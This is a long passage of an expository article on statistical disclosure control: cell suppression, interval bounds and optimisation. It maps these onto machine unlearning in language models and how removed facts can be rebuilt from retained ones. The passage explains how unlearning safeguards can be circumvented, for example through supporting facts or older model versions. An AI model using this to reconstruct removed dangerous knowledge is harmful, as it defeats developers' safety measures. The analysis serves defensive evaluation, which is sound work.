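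If all the hidden cells are positive and have no known upper limits, a reader can calculate a cell if and only if its link is a bridge. A cell that is already zero, however, can go up but not down, so Kao's *Data Security Equals Graph Connectivity* treats its link as one-way, from row to column. A hidden cell is then safe from exact disclosure only if a loop through it follows these directions, a result Kao credits to earlier work by Gusfield. If both hidden cells in column 1 of the rectangle pattern were zero, readers would see that the missing amount in that column was 0. They would then know both cells and could calculate the other two. The four links would still form a loop, but two of them would point into column 1 and none would lead out.

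A computer can find every exposed cell this way in time proportional to the size of the network, whereas linear programming needs two calculations for each cell. But the graph test does not measure the interval, so it would pass a cell with Zayatz's interval of 95 to 105.

The totals can also reveal a combination of hidden cells even when they reveal no single cell. In the rectangle pattern, *x*₁₁ − *x*₂₃ is 21 in every possible solution. Kao calls such a quantity an invariant. Anyone who learns that *x*₁₁ is 30, perhaps from the company behind it, can work out that *x*₂₃ is 9. Kao points out that splitting an exposed cell into finer categories and hiding the pieces has a similar weakness, because readers can still work out the sum of the pieces.

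### Possible values and likely ones

An interval shows which values a hidden cell could have, but not which one a sensible reader would guess. A reader who has only the totals would naturally guess that each row divides among the columns in the same proportions as the whole table. Column 3 holds 60 of the 170, or about 35 percent, so the guess for row 2, column 3 is 35 percent of 40, or about 14. In general, the guess is *r* × *c* / *N*, which statisticians call the independence estimate because it assumes that knowing the row doesn't help predict the column. Here are the true cells, with the estimates in parentheses.

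| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 (21.2) | 12 (17.6) | 18 (21.2) |
| Row 2 | 6 (14.1) | 25 (11.8) | **9** (14.1) |
| Row 3 | 24 (24.7) | 13 (20.6) | 33 (24.7) |

The guess for the sensitive 9 is 14.1, which is more than 50 percent too high. The guess for the 24 in row 3, column 1 is 24.7, which is only 3 percent off. Hiding the 24 therefore conceals very little, even though the totals give it a wider interval (0 to 60) than the 9 (0 to 40).

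To see why, write each cell as its estimate multiplied by a correction *q*:

*x* = (*r* × *c* / *N*) × *q*, or log *x* = log *r* + log *c* − log *N* + log *q*.

The correction is 0.64 for the 9 and 0.97 for the 24. The corrections furthest from 1 are 2.1, for the 25 in row 2, and 0.42, for the 6 beside it. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each cell as a sum of terms like these. The simplest one for a two-way table leaves out the correction, so the totals determine every estimate. An agency that publishes the totals has published the first three terms, so suppression can conceal only the correction, which is the part of a cell that the totals do not predict.

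Dobra, Erosheva and Fienberg make the same point from the user's side. If a log-linear model fits a table well, users need, at least in principle, only the totals it depends on. But no fairly simple log-linear model reasonably fitted their own table, which had 65,536 cells and came from sixteen yes-or-no measures of disability in a US survey of older people. This was partly because the models all substantially underestimated the largest cell, the 3,853 people who were healthy on every measure, so knowing how common each disability was did not predict how many people had none.

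The same limit applies to a model that must stay generally competent with each part. A model that can draw children and can draw people drinking wine has most of what it needs to draw a child drinking wine, so that combination is like the 24. The reaction between two household cleaners is more like the 9 or the 25, because it is hard to predict from what each product does alone. The added-value test in the previous section makes this comparison by experiment, using the success rate of people who have only the parts, *s*₀, in place of the independence estimate.

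A developer needs to run the experiment because no formula predicts what a model could work out from its other knowledge. Even a model retrained without the forget set might be able to handle the combination, just as a reader with only the totals can still guess 24.7.

Published cells narrow the interval and also improve the guess. *Preserving Confidentiality of High-dimensional Tabulated Data* (Dobra, Karr and Sanil, 2002) describes iterative proportional fitting, a standard way to reconstruct a table from its totals. The analyst rescales the rows to match their totals, then the columns, and repeats until both match. A reader could apply this method to the hidden cells alone. Suppose the agency hides a different rectangle: the 6 and the 9 in row 2, and the 24 and the 33 in row 3. The hidden cells must add up to 15 and 57 in the rows, and to 30 and 42 in the columns. Starting from equal numbers,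 rescaling the rows gives 7.5 and 7.5 in row 2, and 28.5 and 28.5 in row 3. Each column now adds up to 36. Multiplying column 3 by 42/36 turns the 7.5 in row 2 into 8.75.

That is within 3 percent of the true value of 9. For the earlier rectangle, the method gives 6.4. Both patterns have the same interval, 0 to 15, so an agency that checked only intervals would see no difference between them.

It is debatable whether 8.75 counts as a disclosure, because the reader cannot know that the guess is good, and the same method misses by 29 percent in the other pattern. Dobra, Fienberg and Trottini (2003), in *Assessing the Risk of Disclosure of Confidential Categorical Data*, treat disclosure as a matter of probability, which depends on what the intruder already believed and wants to learn. They show that several common measures of risk follow from different assumptions about the intruder's beliefs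 and aims. One measure is the width of the interval for cells that count only one or two people. Another is the probability that the intruder assigns to the true table. If the numbers are whole and the intruder considers every possible table equally likely, that probability is one divided by the number of possible tables. Each rectangle pattern allows sixteen tables, one for each value from 0 to 15, so the probability is about 6 percent. An intruder who expects proportional rows would consider values in the middle of the range more likely. A careful agency would calculate both the interval and the best guess, and be suspicious of a pattern that passes only one check.

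### Three or more dimensions

Dangerous combinations can have more than two parts, which correspond to tables with more than two dimensions. A three-way table might classify people by age, region and occupation. Its margins include two-way tables, such as age by region, as well as simple totals. A developer who removes a three-part combination but keeps every pair is in a similar position to an agency that hides a three-way table but publishes all its two-way margins. The results below show how much harder it is to judge what these overlapping pieces reveal together, although they are about exact sums and do not carry over to models as theorems.

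Some sets of margins are still easy to handle. Suppose an agency publishes age by region and region by occupation. For each region, the reader then knows the totals of an ordinary two-way table of age by occupation. The row totals come from the first published table, the column totals come from the second, and the grand total is the region's population. If the worked table described one region, the bounds on the sensitive cell would again be 0 and 40.

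In *Bounds for cell entries in contingency tables induced by fixed marginal totals*, Dobra and Fienberg (2001) extend this to all decomposable sets of margins. A set is decomposable if an analyst can join its tables one at a time so that the variables each new table shares with the earlier ones all appear together in one of those earlier tables. The upper limit for a cell is the smallest published total that includes it. For the lower limit, the analyst adds up the totals that include the cell, subtracts the totals for the overlaps, and uses zero if the result is negative. In the regional example, the overlap is the region's population, so the lower limit is *r* + *c* − *N*, or zero if that is negative.

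Dobra and Fienberg apply this to 1,841 workers at a Czechoslovak car factory, classified by six characteristics with two categories each, such as whether they smoked. They suppose an agency releases three overlapping tables covering two, three and four of the six characteristics. One cell of the full table contains 44 workers, and its limits are 0 and 88. Another contains a single worker, who might well be identifiable, and its limits are 0 and 25. The lower limit is 0 in every cell, so this release does not prove that any particular combination of characteristics occurred.

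When the set of margins is not decomposable, there is generally no such formula, and running two linear programs for every cell soon becomes impractical. Dobra, Karr and Sanil mention a 14-way table from a US population survey with 4.5 billion cells, of which only about 76,000 are not zero. They use the generalized shuttle algorithm, which starts with loose limits on all the cells and on sums of cells. If two quantities add up to a third, the limits on any two of them imply limits on the remaining one, so the algorithm keeps using improved limits to tighten others until nothing changes. The resulting limits are always valid but not always the tightest possible, and finding the tightest takes a further search.

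Another weakness of linear programs in these tables is that they allow fractions. This doesn't matter for two-way tables with whole-number totals, because the limits come out whole. In the car factory data, when Dobra and Fienberg fixed only two-way totals, one upper limit came out as 312.67 instead of 312, which is harmless. Dobra, Fienberg and colleagues give a worse case in *Confidentiality Protection and Utility for Contingency Table Data*. For one cell of a small four-way table, the linear program gives an upper limit of 1.67, but the largest whole number that fits is 0. Only one table of whole numbers has those totals, so publishing them reveals every cell. In *Partial Information Releases for Confidential Contingency Table Entries*, Slavković (2009) reviews results showing that this kind of error can grow exponentially, and concludes that limits from linear programs may often be a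 poor way to detect a disclosure.

A large number of possible tables does not guarantee safety either. Dobra, Fienberg and colleagues examine a trial of a painkiller in 193 patients, classified by treatment center, patient status, treatment and response. Releasing three particular three-way margins would leave 908 possible tables, but four cells would be the same in all of them. One margin shows that no patient of the first status at the second center had an excellent response, so the count must be zero in both treatment groups of that status. Another margin shows that four patients at this center had an excellent response to the active drug, so all four must have been of the second status. By the same reasoning, exactly three patients of the second status had an excellent response to the placebo.

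When agencies publish only one-way totals, a cell that could be 0 or 15 could also be any whole number in between, however many dimensions the table has. De Loera and Onn (2006), in *Markov bases of three-way tables are arbitrarily complicated*, explain that any table with those totals can be turned into any other by steps that change each cell by at most one, like the step around the loop described above, so no value gets skipped. Agencies had assumed the same was true whatever totals they published.

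For three-way tables with all their two-way margins published, the assumption is false. De Loera and Onn give the margins of a 6 × 4 × 3 table in which one cell can be 0 or 2 but not 1. They also prove that for any finite list of non-negative whole numbers, some three-way table with only three layers has a cell whose possible values are exactly the numbers on that list. For instance, a cell might have an interval of 0 to 1,000 but only two possible values, 0 and 1,000. Anyone who knew that the cell was not zero would then know that it was 1,000.

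Their proof starts with equations. For the values 0 and 2, these are *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 1 and *y*₀ = 2*y*₁, where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are nonnegative integers. One of *y*₁ and *y*₂ must be 1 and the other 0, so *y*₀ can only be 2 or 0. De Loera and Onn had already shown how to turn any such system of equations into a three-way table with fixed margins, in which *y*₀ is one of the cells. The standard construction gives a 16 × 11 × 3 table, which they reduced by hand to 6 × 4 × 3. The same method works for a longer list of values, using more *y*'s.

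It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The constructions rely on margins that contain zeros. De Loera and Onn leave open whether gaps can be arbitrary without them, and whether any class of real data behaves this way. Large real tables do tend to contain many zeros, as the population survey shows. Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Markov bases* (2023) proves that the steps between tables can remain arbitrarily complicated even if some cells are allowed to go below zero along the way, when those cells are chosen badly.

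An agency could instead test each value in the interval by checking whether any table with the published margins has that value in the cell. De Loera and Onn, in *The Complexity of Three-Way Statistical Tables*, prove that this problem is computationally intractable in general, even for tables with only three layers. According to *Convex Discrete Optimization*, determining whether a cell has only one possible value is also intractable in general, but an efficient method exists for tables that can grow in only one direction. A series of monthly tables with the same rows and columns would qualify.

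## Choosing which other cells to hide

An agency that can calculate the feasibility interval for any pattern of hidden cells can look for the pattern that loses the least information while giving every sensitive cell a wide enough interval. Statisticians call this the cell suppression problem.

The required width follows from the rule that made the cell sensitive. In the earlier cell of 100,000, company A contributed 50,000, company B 49,000 and small firms 1,000. If *p* is 10, B's estimate of A's figure must be at least 55,000. Once the agency has hidden the cell, B can only subtract its own 49,000 from the highest value the cell could have, so that value must be at least 104,000. In general, according to SDCTools, the interval must extend above the true value by at least (*p*/100) · *x*₁ − (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂), which here is 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. Agencies often require the same distance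 below the true value.

### Four ways to protect the 9

Here is the worked table again, with its sensitive 9 in row 2, column 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 25 | **9** | 40 |
| Row 3 | 24 | 13 | 33 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 60 | 170 |

Four rectangles have the 9 at one corner. If the cost of hiding a cell is its value, they compare as follows.

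| Rows and columns used | Extra cells hidden | Cost | Interval for the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 3 | 6, 18, 30 | 54 | 0 to 15 |
| Rows 1 and 2, columns 2 and 3 | 25, 18, 12 | 55 | 0 to 27 |
| Rows 2 and 3, columns 1 and 3 | 6, 33, 24 | 63 | 0 to 15 |
| Rows 2 and 3, columns 2 and 3 | 25, 33, 13 | 71 | 0 to 34 |

*Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) gives a quick way to work out such intervals. As the 9 rises, the other hidden cell in its row and the one in its column must fall by the same amount, so the 9 can rise only by the smaller of the two. In the pattern that costs 54, those cells are 6 and 18, so the 9 can rise only to 15. In the pattern that costs 55, they are 25 and 18, so it can rise to 27.

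An agency that only wants to prevent exact disclosure should choose the lowest-cost pattern, which costs 54. If the interval has to reach 19, that pattern fails. (A *p*% rule would rarely require so much protection for such a small cell, but this example makes the trade-off easy to see.) The pattern that costs 63 also fails, since it hides more than the lowest-cost pattern but protects the 9 no better. The best choice is then a pattern that costs 55. None of the patterns that use a longer loop or hide a total costs less.

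### Writing it as an integer program

An integer program is an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let *a*ᵢ be the true value of cell *i* and *w*ᵢ the cost of hiding it. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the agency hides the cell and 0 if it publishes it. The agency minimizes

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

on the condition that for each sensitive cell *k* there are two complete tables, *f* and *g*, such that:

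- the rows and columns of both tables add up;
- *a*ᵢ − *L*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ≤ *f*ᵢ ≤ *a*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ*s*ᵢ for every cell *i*, and likewise for *g*ᵢ;
- *f*ₖ is at or below the required lower end of the interval, and *g*ₖ is at or above the required upper end.

*L*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are how far below and above the true value of cell *i* a reader would consider possible. If *s*ᵢ is 0, the second condition means both tables must contain the cell's true value, as the published table does. The tables *f* and *g* prove that a reader cannot rule out a low or a high value for the sensitive cell. For the pattern with an objective value of 55, one suitable *g* has the rows (30, 22, 8), (6, 15, 19) and (24, 13, 33).

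Dulá, Fagan and Massell (2004), in *Tabular Statistical Disclosure Control*, call this the Kelly formulation, after the researcher who proposed it in 1990. It quickly becomes very large because every sensitive cell needs its own *f* and *g*. Fischetti and Salazar (2001), in *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints*, calculate that a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, in which 5 percent of the cells are sensitive, needs more than 10 million variables and 20 million constraints.

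The number of possible patterns doubles with each additional cell, so more computing power helps only up to a point. In the worked table, the agency can hide or publish each of the other eight inner cells, which gives 256 patterns. A table with ten rows and ten columns has more than 10²⁹. The problem is NP-hard, so there is very probably no method that is fast on every table.

The difficulty comes from having to hide a cell completely or not at all. *A Unified Mathematical Programming Framework for different Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* (Salazar-González, 2002) shows that the problem becomes much easier if the agency can publish a range of any width for a cell. But the best solution then affects more cells, and SDCTools reports that agencies believe most users prefer actual figures. Ranges can also reveal the true values. Cox proves that if an agency assumes readers can already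 estimate each cell to within the same margin above and below, say 20 percent, the tightest possible range for every hidden cell has the true value exactly in the middle.

### Protecting one cell at a time

Agencies with large tables usually settle for a good pattern instead of the best one, building it by protecting one sensitive cell at a time. Cox's *Using Mathematical Networks for Disclosure Limitation* describes how to do this with the network of rows and columns from the previous section. Every cell now has a link, with a penalty for using it. To protect a sensitive cell, a program sends one unit of flow along that cell's link and finds the way back to the start with the lowest total penalty. This forms a loop, and the agency hides every cell on it. Cells that are already hidden have very low penalties, so later loops tend to reuse them.

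In a network, whole-number limits lead to whole-number flows, so a cell is either on the loop or off it. For a single sensitive cell that only needs protection from exact disclosure, this method finds the smallest number of extra cells to hide. That guarantee no longer applies if the interval must also have a certain width, because one loop may not carry enough flow. *A shortest paths heuristic for statistical disclosure control in positive tables* reports that a newer network method is extremely efficient and gives good solutions.

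Tables with three or more dimensions generally do not form networks, so agencies widely use a similar method based on linear programming, which Dulá and colleagues describe. The program raises the sensitive cell to the upper value its interval must reach and finds the set of changes to other cells, with the smallest weighted sum, that makes the totals correct again. It repeats this for the lower end, and the agency hides every cell that changed.

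This can hide too much, even in the worked table. Raising the 9 to 19 means moving 10 units around a loop. Each unit adds a penalty of 54 on the loop through the 6 and 55 on the loop through the 25. The program therefore moves 6 units around the first loop, which reduces the 6 to zero, and the remaining 4 around the second. The agency then hides both loops, for a total penalty of 91, when hiding only the second would have been enough, for a penalty of 55. This happens because the program scales each cell's penalty by how far the cell moved, although the public loses the whole number however little it moved. Cox criticizes the Census Bureau's and Statistics Canada's programs for this reason.

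A clean-up step can correct some of these mistakes. The program goes through the extra cells, largest first, and checks whether the agency could publish each one after all. Here it would release the 30 and then the 6, leaving the pattern that totals 55. This takes a long time on a large table because each check recalculates the intervals of the sensitive cells. Agencies also hide fewer cells unnecessarily if they start with the sensitive cells that need the most protection, since the cells they hide for these often protect others too.

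### Solving the whole table

Fischetti and Salazar use a method called branch-and-cut, which finds the best pattern and proves that no other pattern is better. It starts with almost none of the millions of constraints and adds only those that turn out to be needed.

On the worked table, a simplified version of the program would start by hiding only the 9. It would then do the reader's calculation, which gives exactly 9. For the 9 to rise to 19, other hidden numbers in row 2 must be able to offset the extra 10. The 6 is too small to do this alone, so every safe pattern must hide either the 25 or the row's total. Every safe pattern must also hide another number in column 3. Of the choices that meet both conditions, hiding the 25 and the 18 gives the smallest sum of additional hidden numbers, 43.

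The reader's calculation still gives 9, because the 25 is now the only hidden number in column 2. So the program adds the condition that a safe pattern must hide another number in column 2 or the total of row 2. Of the patterns that meet all the conditions, the one with the least information loss also hides the 12, for a loss of 55. It is safe because the reader can only tell that the 9 is between 0 and 27. Every safe pattern has to meet these conditions, so none can have a smaller loss.

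On large tables, the program first allows partly hidden cells, because this makes each step much faster. If the solution hides, for example, 40 percent of a cell, the program splits the problem into two branches, one with that cell hidden and one with it published. It abandons any branch that is sure to lose more information than a safe pattern it already has.

Fischetti and Salazar tested the method on ten real tables, using an ordinary late-1990s PC. A two-dimensional table with 16,514 cells took about a minute. A four-dimensional table with only 4,992 cells took 82 minutes, so the number of dimensions matters more than the number of cells. *Models and algorithms for the 2-dimensional cell suppression problem* (1999) had already reported exact solutions for two-dimensional tables with up to 250,000 cells, 10,000 of them sensitive.

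Exact solutions also show how much information quicker methods lose unnecessarily. Fischetti and Salazar's own quick method, which the program runs first to get a safe pattern, found the best pattern for two of the ten tables. For the other eight, its patterns lost 2 to 90 percent more information than necessary. They think the methods agencies commonly use are no better, and that nobody had noticed because nobody could calculate the best pattern for a complex table.

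### Large tables with many levels

Most official tables contain subtotals, such as those for districts within states within a country. τ-ARGUS, a software package for protecting tables, offers two main ways to handle subtotals, and both divide the publication into small tables without them.

The hypercube method considers only rectangles, or boxes in three or more dimensions. For each sensitive cell, it lists every box with that cell at one corner, estimates the interval each box would give, and hides the corners of the best one. On the worked table, it would compare the four rectangles above and make the right choice. It is very fast, but it misses patterns that lose less information and are not boxes, and it doesn't count the protection a sensitive cell already gets from hidden cells outside the box.

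The other method, Modular, starts with the most general table, such as industries by states, and uses branch-and-cut to find the best pattern of hidden cells. Some cells in that table are totals in more detailed tables. Modular keeps those totals published or hidden, as already decided, while it finds the best pattern for each detailed table. If a detailed table has no solution, usually because too many of its cells are empty, Modular has to hide another total and go back to the table above. Because it solves each table separately, the combined pattern may not be the best for the whole publication.

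SDCTools reports a 2006 comparison on German turnover tax statistics. One version of the hypercube method protected intervals, and the other prevented only exact disclosure.

| Method | Extra cells hidden, state level | Extra cells hidden, national level | Share of total value hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 1,675 (10.0%) | 7 | 2.7% |
| Hypercube, exact disclosure only | 2,369 (14.1%) | 8 | 2.4% |
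| Hypercube, with intervals | 2,930 (17.4%) | 22 | 5.7% |

The gap was wider in a 2004 study of artificial data. On its largest table, with 148,140 cells, the extra cells made up 23 percent of the total value with the hypercube method and 4 percent with Modular. But Modular is slower. It took about an hour to protect a two-dimensional table of more than 800,000 cells and about 11 hours to protect a three-dimensional one with 148,140 cells. The hypercube method protected the three-dimensional table in about two minutes, but it prevented only exact disclosure and hid 28 percent more extra cells.

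These studies are old, but the second edition of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) still includes the comparison and recommends Modular in most cases. This seems right, because the program runs only once and users have to work with the gaps in the table for years.

### Who loses information

The weights *w*ᵢ determine whose figures the program hides. If all cells have the same weight, the program minimizes the number of hidden cells, as the Census Bureau's did in 1977. According to SDCTools, this often hides many large cells. If each cell's weight is its value, the program hides smaller cells instead, often those for small places and small industries. An agency can instead weight each cell by the number of businesses in it, so that the program avoids hiding figures that describe many businesses.

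Setting the cost to log(1 + *a*ᵢ) is a compromise, since a cell of 1,000 then has only about one and a half times the cost of a cell of 100. Cox reports that Statistics Canada based its costs on logarithms, while the Census Bureau used the cell values themselves.

In the worked table, two rectangles let the interval reach 19, and each hides three extra cells. If the penalty for hiding a cell is the same for every cell, the two rectangles tie. If the penalty is based on the cell's value, the program chooses the rectangle in rows 1 and 2, which hides the 18 and the 12 in row 1 and nothing in row 3. If row 1 is a region whose figures many people need, the agency can raise the penalties for those two cells. Once the combined increase is more than 16, the program hides the 33 and the 13 in row 3 instead.

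In tables with subtotals, SDCTools found that setting each cell's cost to something like the square root of its value can hide fewer cells than using equal costs, even though equal costs should hide the fewest. Equal costs make Modular more likely to hide subtotals, and each hidden subtotal requires hiding more cells in the tables below it. SDCTools advises agencies to try several settings on large tables.

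A developer who removes harmless supporting facts from a model also has to decide how much each one matters. Counting the removed facts gives a basic fact the same weight as an obscure one. Weighting facts by how often users ask about them would protect popular subjects and put most of the loss on rare ones, such as an uncommon disease, where users may have few other sources.

### Linked tables

A pattern that protects a cell in one table can fail when the agency publishes another table. Suppose the agency protects the 9 with the pattern that costs 55, then publishes a second table that splits row 1, column 2 into small and large companies and shows their total, 12. A reader who puts the 12 back into the first table can calculate the 18 from row 1 and then the 9 from column 3. Fischetti and Salazar cite work from 1998 that used linear programming to extract confidential information from surveys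 published by reputable statistical offices.

The usual remedy is to hide each suppressed cell in every table that contains it, protect those tables again, and repeat until nothing changes. Some cells can still be at risk, because the program checks each table separately while a reader can combine them. In the German tax study, intervals calculated from all the equations together showed that about 4 percent of the sensitive cells were still at risk after Modular, and about 6 percent after the hypercube method that prevented only exact disclosure. SDCTools considers this a modest risk, since the calculation takes considerable effort and in some cases only another company in the data could use the result.

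Adding finer detail to a table also increases the number of cells hidden at coarser levels. Extending German state tables from districts down to communities raised the number of hidden district-level cells by 10 to 30 percent with Modular and by 70 to 80 percent with the hypercube method.

Sometimes the best solution is to publish fewer details. For the German census of horticulture, statisticians had to protect 23 tables, three of which were linked and extremely detailed. Repeating the procedure on these three barely reduced the number of new gaps. The agricultural experts then realized they did not need figures by both district and size of business. After the statisticians replaced the three tables with simpler ones, the procedure finished after one round.

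A developer that has released several models has a similar problem. If an older version is still available, users can ask it for the supporting facts that the developer removed from the new one.

### Cells with a single contributor

A company that is alone in a hidden cell knows that cell's value. If one company accounts for all of the 25 in the worked table, it can subtract the 25 and the published 6 from 40 to get the 9. The company behind the 18 can get the 9 from column 3, as 60 − 33 − 18. The company behind the 12 can do the same after calculating the 18 from row 1. With the wasteful pattern, which had a total of 91, the company behind the 25 could only have narrowed the 9 to a range of 0 to 15.

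Salazar-González deals with this by including several attackers in the integer program, each with its own knowledge. When the attacker is a company alone in a cell, both limits on that cell equal the true value. This approach is thorough but takes a lot of computation, because the program needs a separate pair of tables for every combination of attacker and sensitive cell.

τ-ARGUS uses simpler safeguards. The hypercube method puts any cell with a single contributor into at least two boxes. Modular only makes sure that two such companies are not the only hidden cells in a row or column, where each could calculate the other's figure. In the parts of the German tax data that the researchers checked, Modular still left about 0.08 percent of single-contributor cells open to another such company.

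Unlearning has many more potential insiders than cell suppression. A chemist who uses a model may already know a supporting fact that the developer removed, so removing it protects the combination only from people who don't know that fact.

### Patterns that only look safe

Some programs choose cells by rules of thumb and never calculate the intervals. Cox gives this example.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Total |
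|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | D | D | D | 9 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 6 | D | D | 6 | 20 |
| Row 3 | D | 5 | 5 | D | 15 |
| Row 4 | D | 5 | 6 | D | 25 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 80 |

Every row and column has at least two hidden cells, but the cell in row 1, column 1 is a bridge in the graph test. The hidden cells in rows 1 and 2 add up to 19 and those in columns 2 and 3 add up to 18, so the value in row 1, column 1 must be 1. Cox wrote in 2009 that many organizations still chose cells by hand or with programs that imitated the manual method.

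Hiding more cells is not always enough. In another of Cox's examples, a 3 × 3 × 15 table of counts, the agency hides all 135 inner cells and publishes only totals. In five of the fifteen layers, readers can work out from the row and column totals that a particular cell must be at least 1. These five cells are in the same stack, which has a published total of 5, so each must be exactly 1. The same happens in two other stacks, so readers can recover fifteen hidden counts in all. The agency has no more inner cells to hide, so it would have to withhold some of the totals.

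## Finding and removing the facts from which a model can rebuild the target

A statistical agency can see its whole table when it chooses which harmless cells to hide. A developer has no list of what a model knows or what follows from it, so the developer first has to find the facts from which the model could rebuild the target, and then decide which of them to remove.

### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally, using family relations. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, and after unlearning the model can no longer answer when asked who her child is. It still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who asks for those two facts can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child, or at least her stepchild.

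Let *K* be the set of facts the model knows and *R* a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y". The deductive closure, Ω(*K*, *R*), is everything in *K* plus everything the rules yield when someone applies them again and again until nothing new appears. A method that removes a set of facts *U* has deeply unlearned the target *k* if

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*).

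The target must not follow from the facts that remain. If it does, the unlearning is only superficial, even though the target itself is gone.

Removing everything about the Ross family would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal removal set, which achieves deep unlearning but would fail to if the developer put back any part of it. If the model knows only the three facts above, there are two minimal sets, each consisting of the target and one of the supporting facts. Removing all three facts also works, but one of the removals is unnecessary. A minimal set is not always the smallest possible one, because choosing a different fact to remove early on may lead to a smaller set.

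To generate such sets, a program starts with the target and finds every way the rules could produce it. In each combination of supporting facts that is still intact, it randomly marks one fact for removal. The marked fact may itself follow from other facts, so the program treats it as a new target and repeats the search. Once every combination is broken, the program checks the marked facts one by one and restores any that the developer can keep without exposing the target, much like the clean-up step in cell suppression. Repeating the process with different random choices gives several minimal sets. For more than half of the facts in the test described below, the program found between 6 and 17 such sets.

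Two measures compare what a method actually removed, *U*, with the minimal set *U*\* that it came closest to removing in full:

recall = |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|

accuracy = share of the facts outside *U*\* that the model still knows

For example, if the closest minimal set has 10 facts and the method removes 8 of them, recall is 0.8. If the model knew 700 facts and keeps 552 of the 690 facts outside that set, accuracy is also 0.8. Any removal that blocks every deduction must contain at least one complete minimal set, so any recall below 1, even a high one such as 0.8, means that the target still follows from the remaining facts, unless the program failed to generate the set that the method removed.

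For their test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts, such as birth years and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing one family relation from others. They trained four language models on the facts, then tried to remove 55 of the family relations, one at a time. They compared gradient ascent, a more cautious variant called negative preference optimization (NPO), and two methods that train a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then steer the original away from the copy.

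No method reached 0.8 on both measures. The best result came from gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model. To remove a single fact, the model lost 23 percent of the other facts by the time recall reached 0.8. Removing only the target itself did very little harm. Most of the damage was close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relations. These results are from 2024, on models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, and the larger models did somewhat better than the smaller ones.

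### Inferences without fixed rules

Family relations suit this approach because a few dozen rules cover most of them, though the published list includes a rule that counts a child's husband or wife as a child too. Most other knowledge has no such rules. Removing the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano may leave a model with the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue for a looser test, in which a strong language model rates from 0 to 5 how well the remaining facts support the target.

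They also record the model's confidence in each fact, because its knowledge can be partial. They give it a question with the options Yes, No and Unknown, and calculate the entropy of its answer. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option. A fact counts as known if the model picks Yes and the entropy is at most 1.

In one of their cases, the target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised this fact's entropy from 0.25 to 1.13, so it appeared to have worked. But the model still retained the facts that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.51) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.44). No sensible rule would deduce the building's designer from these two facts, but the judge inferred it, as a well-informed reader probably would.

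Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using 200 targets per model from an encyclopedic database. In most cases, the measured forgetting fell by at least 20 percent once they took supporting facts into account. For one method on Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.53. They also found that facts the model was unsure of still helped the judge, so ignoring those facts made unlearning look more effective than it was.

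The judge is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a determined reader. On 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. Where they disagreed, the students had often missed a route through 50 to 100 related facts, or the judge had missed an inference with several steps, and either error can hide a leak.

It would help to know in advance which facts are likely to leak. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) found that whether well-connected facts are harder to remove depends on the method, even though there are more ways to rebuild them. The study scored questions about Harry Potter and about US senators by how many people and things each one named and how close these were to the central figures in a network of who appears with whom. Before unlearning, four models answered the better-connected questions correctly more often, with correlations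 of 0.39 to 0.51. Training the models to give generic answers weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent, combined with a penalty for changing other answers, reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25, possibly because well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set and so are damaged repeatedly.

Shah and colleagues then rewrote poorly connected questions to name an extra person or thing. This raised correct answers from 11 to 69 percent in models unlearned with the generic-answer method, but lowered them from 13 to 4 percent in models unlearned with gradient ascent. The added name may be a clue, which would explain the rise but not the fall. Their account also fits badly with the results before rewriting, when well-connected questions had the higher success rate even after gradient ascent, 37 percent against 13. The reversal therefore needs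 confirmation, but a developer can already conclude that the unlearning method may affect which supporting facts matter.

### Joining facts with and without written reasoning

Deep unlearning assumes that either the user or the model will combine the remaining facts to rebuild the target. A patient user can always do this by asking for each fact separately. If the model combines them unaided, even a user who doesn't know which facts to ask for can recover the target.

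Models are much better at combining facts when they write out their reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including GPT-4o, were trained on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. When the models had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two newly taught facts, but they could succeed if one of the two was a real fact from their original training. They did well when they wrote out the steps.

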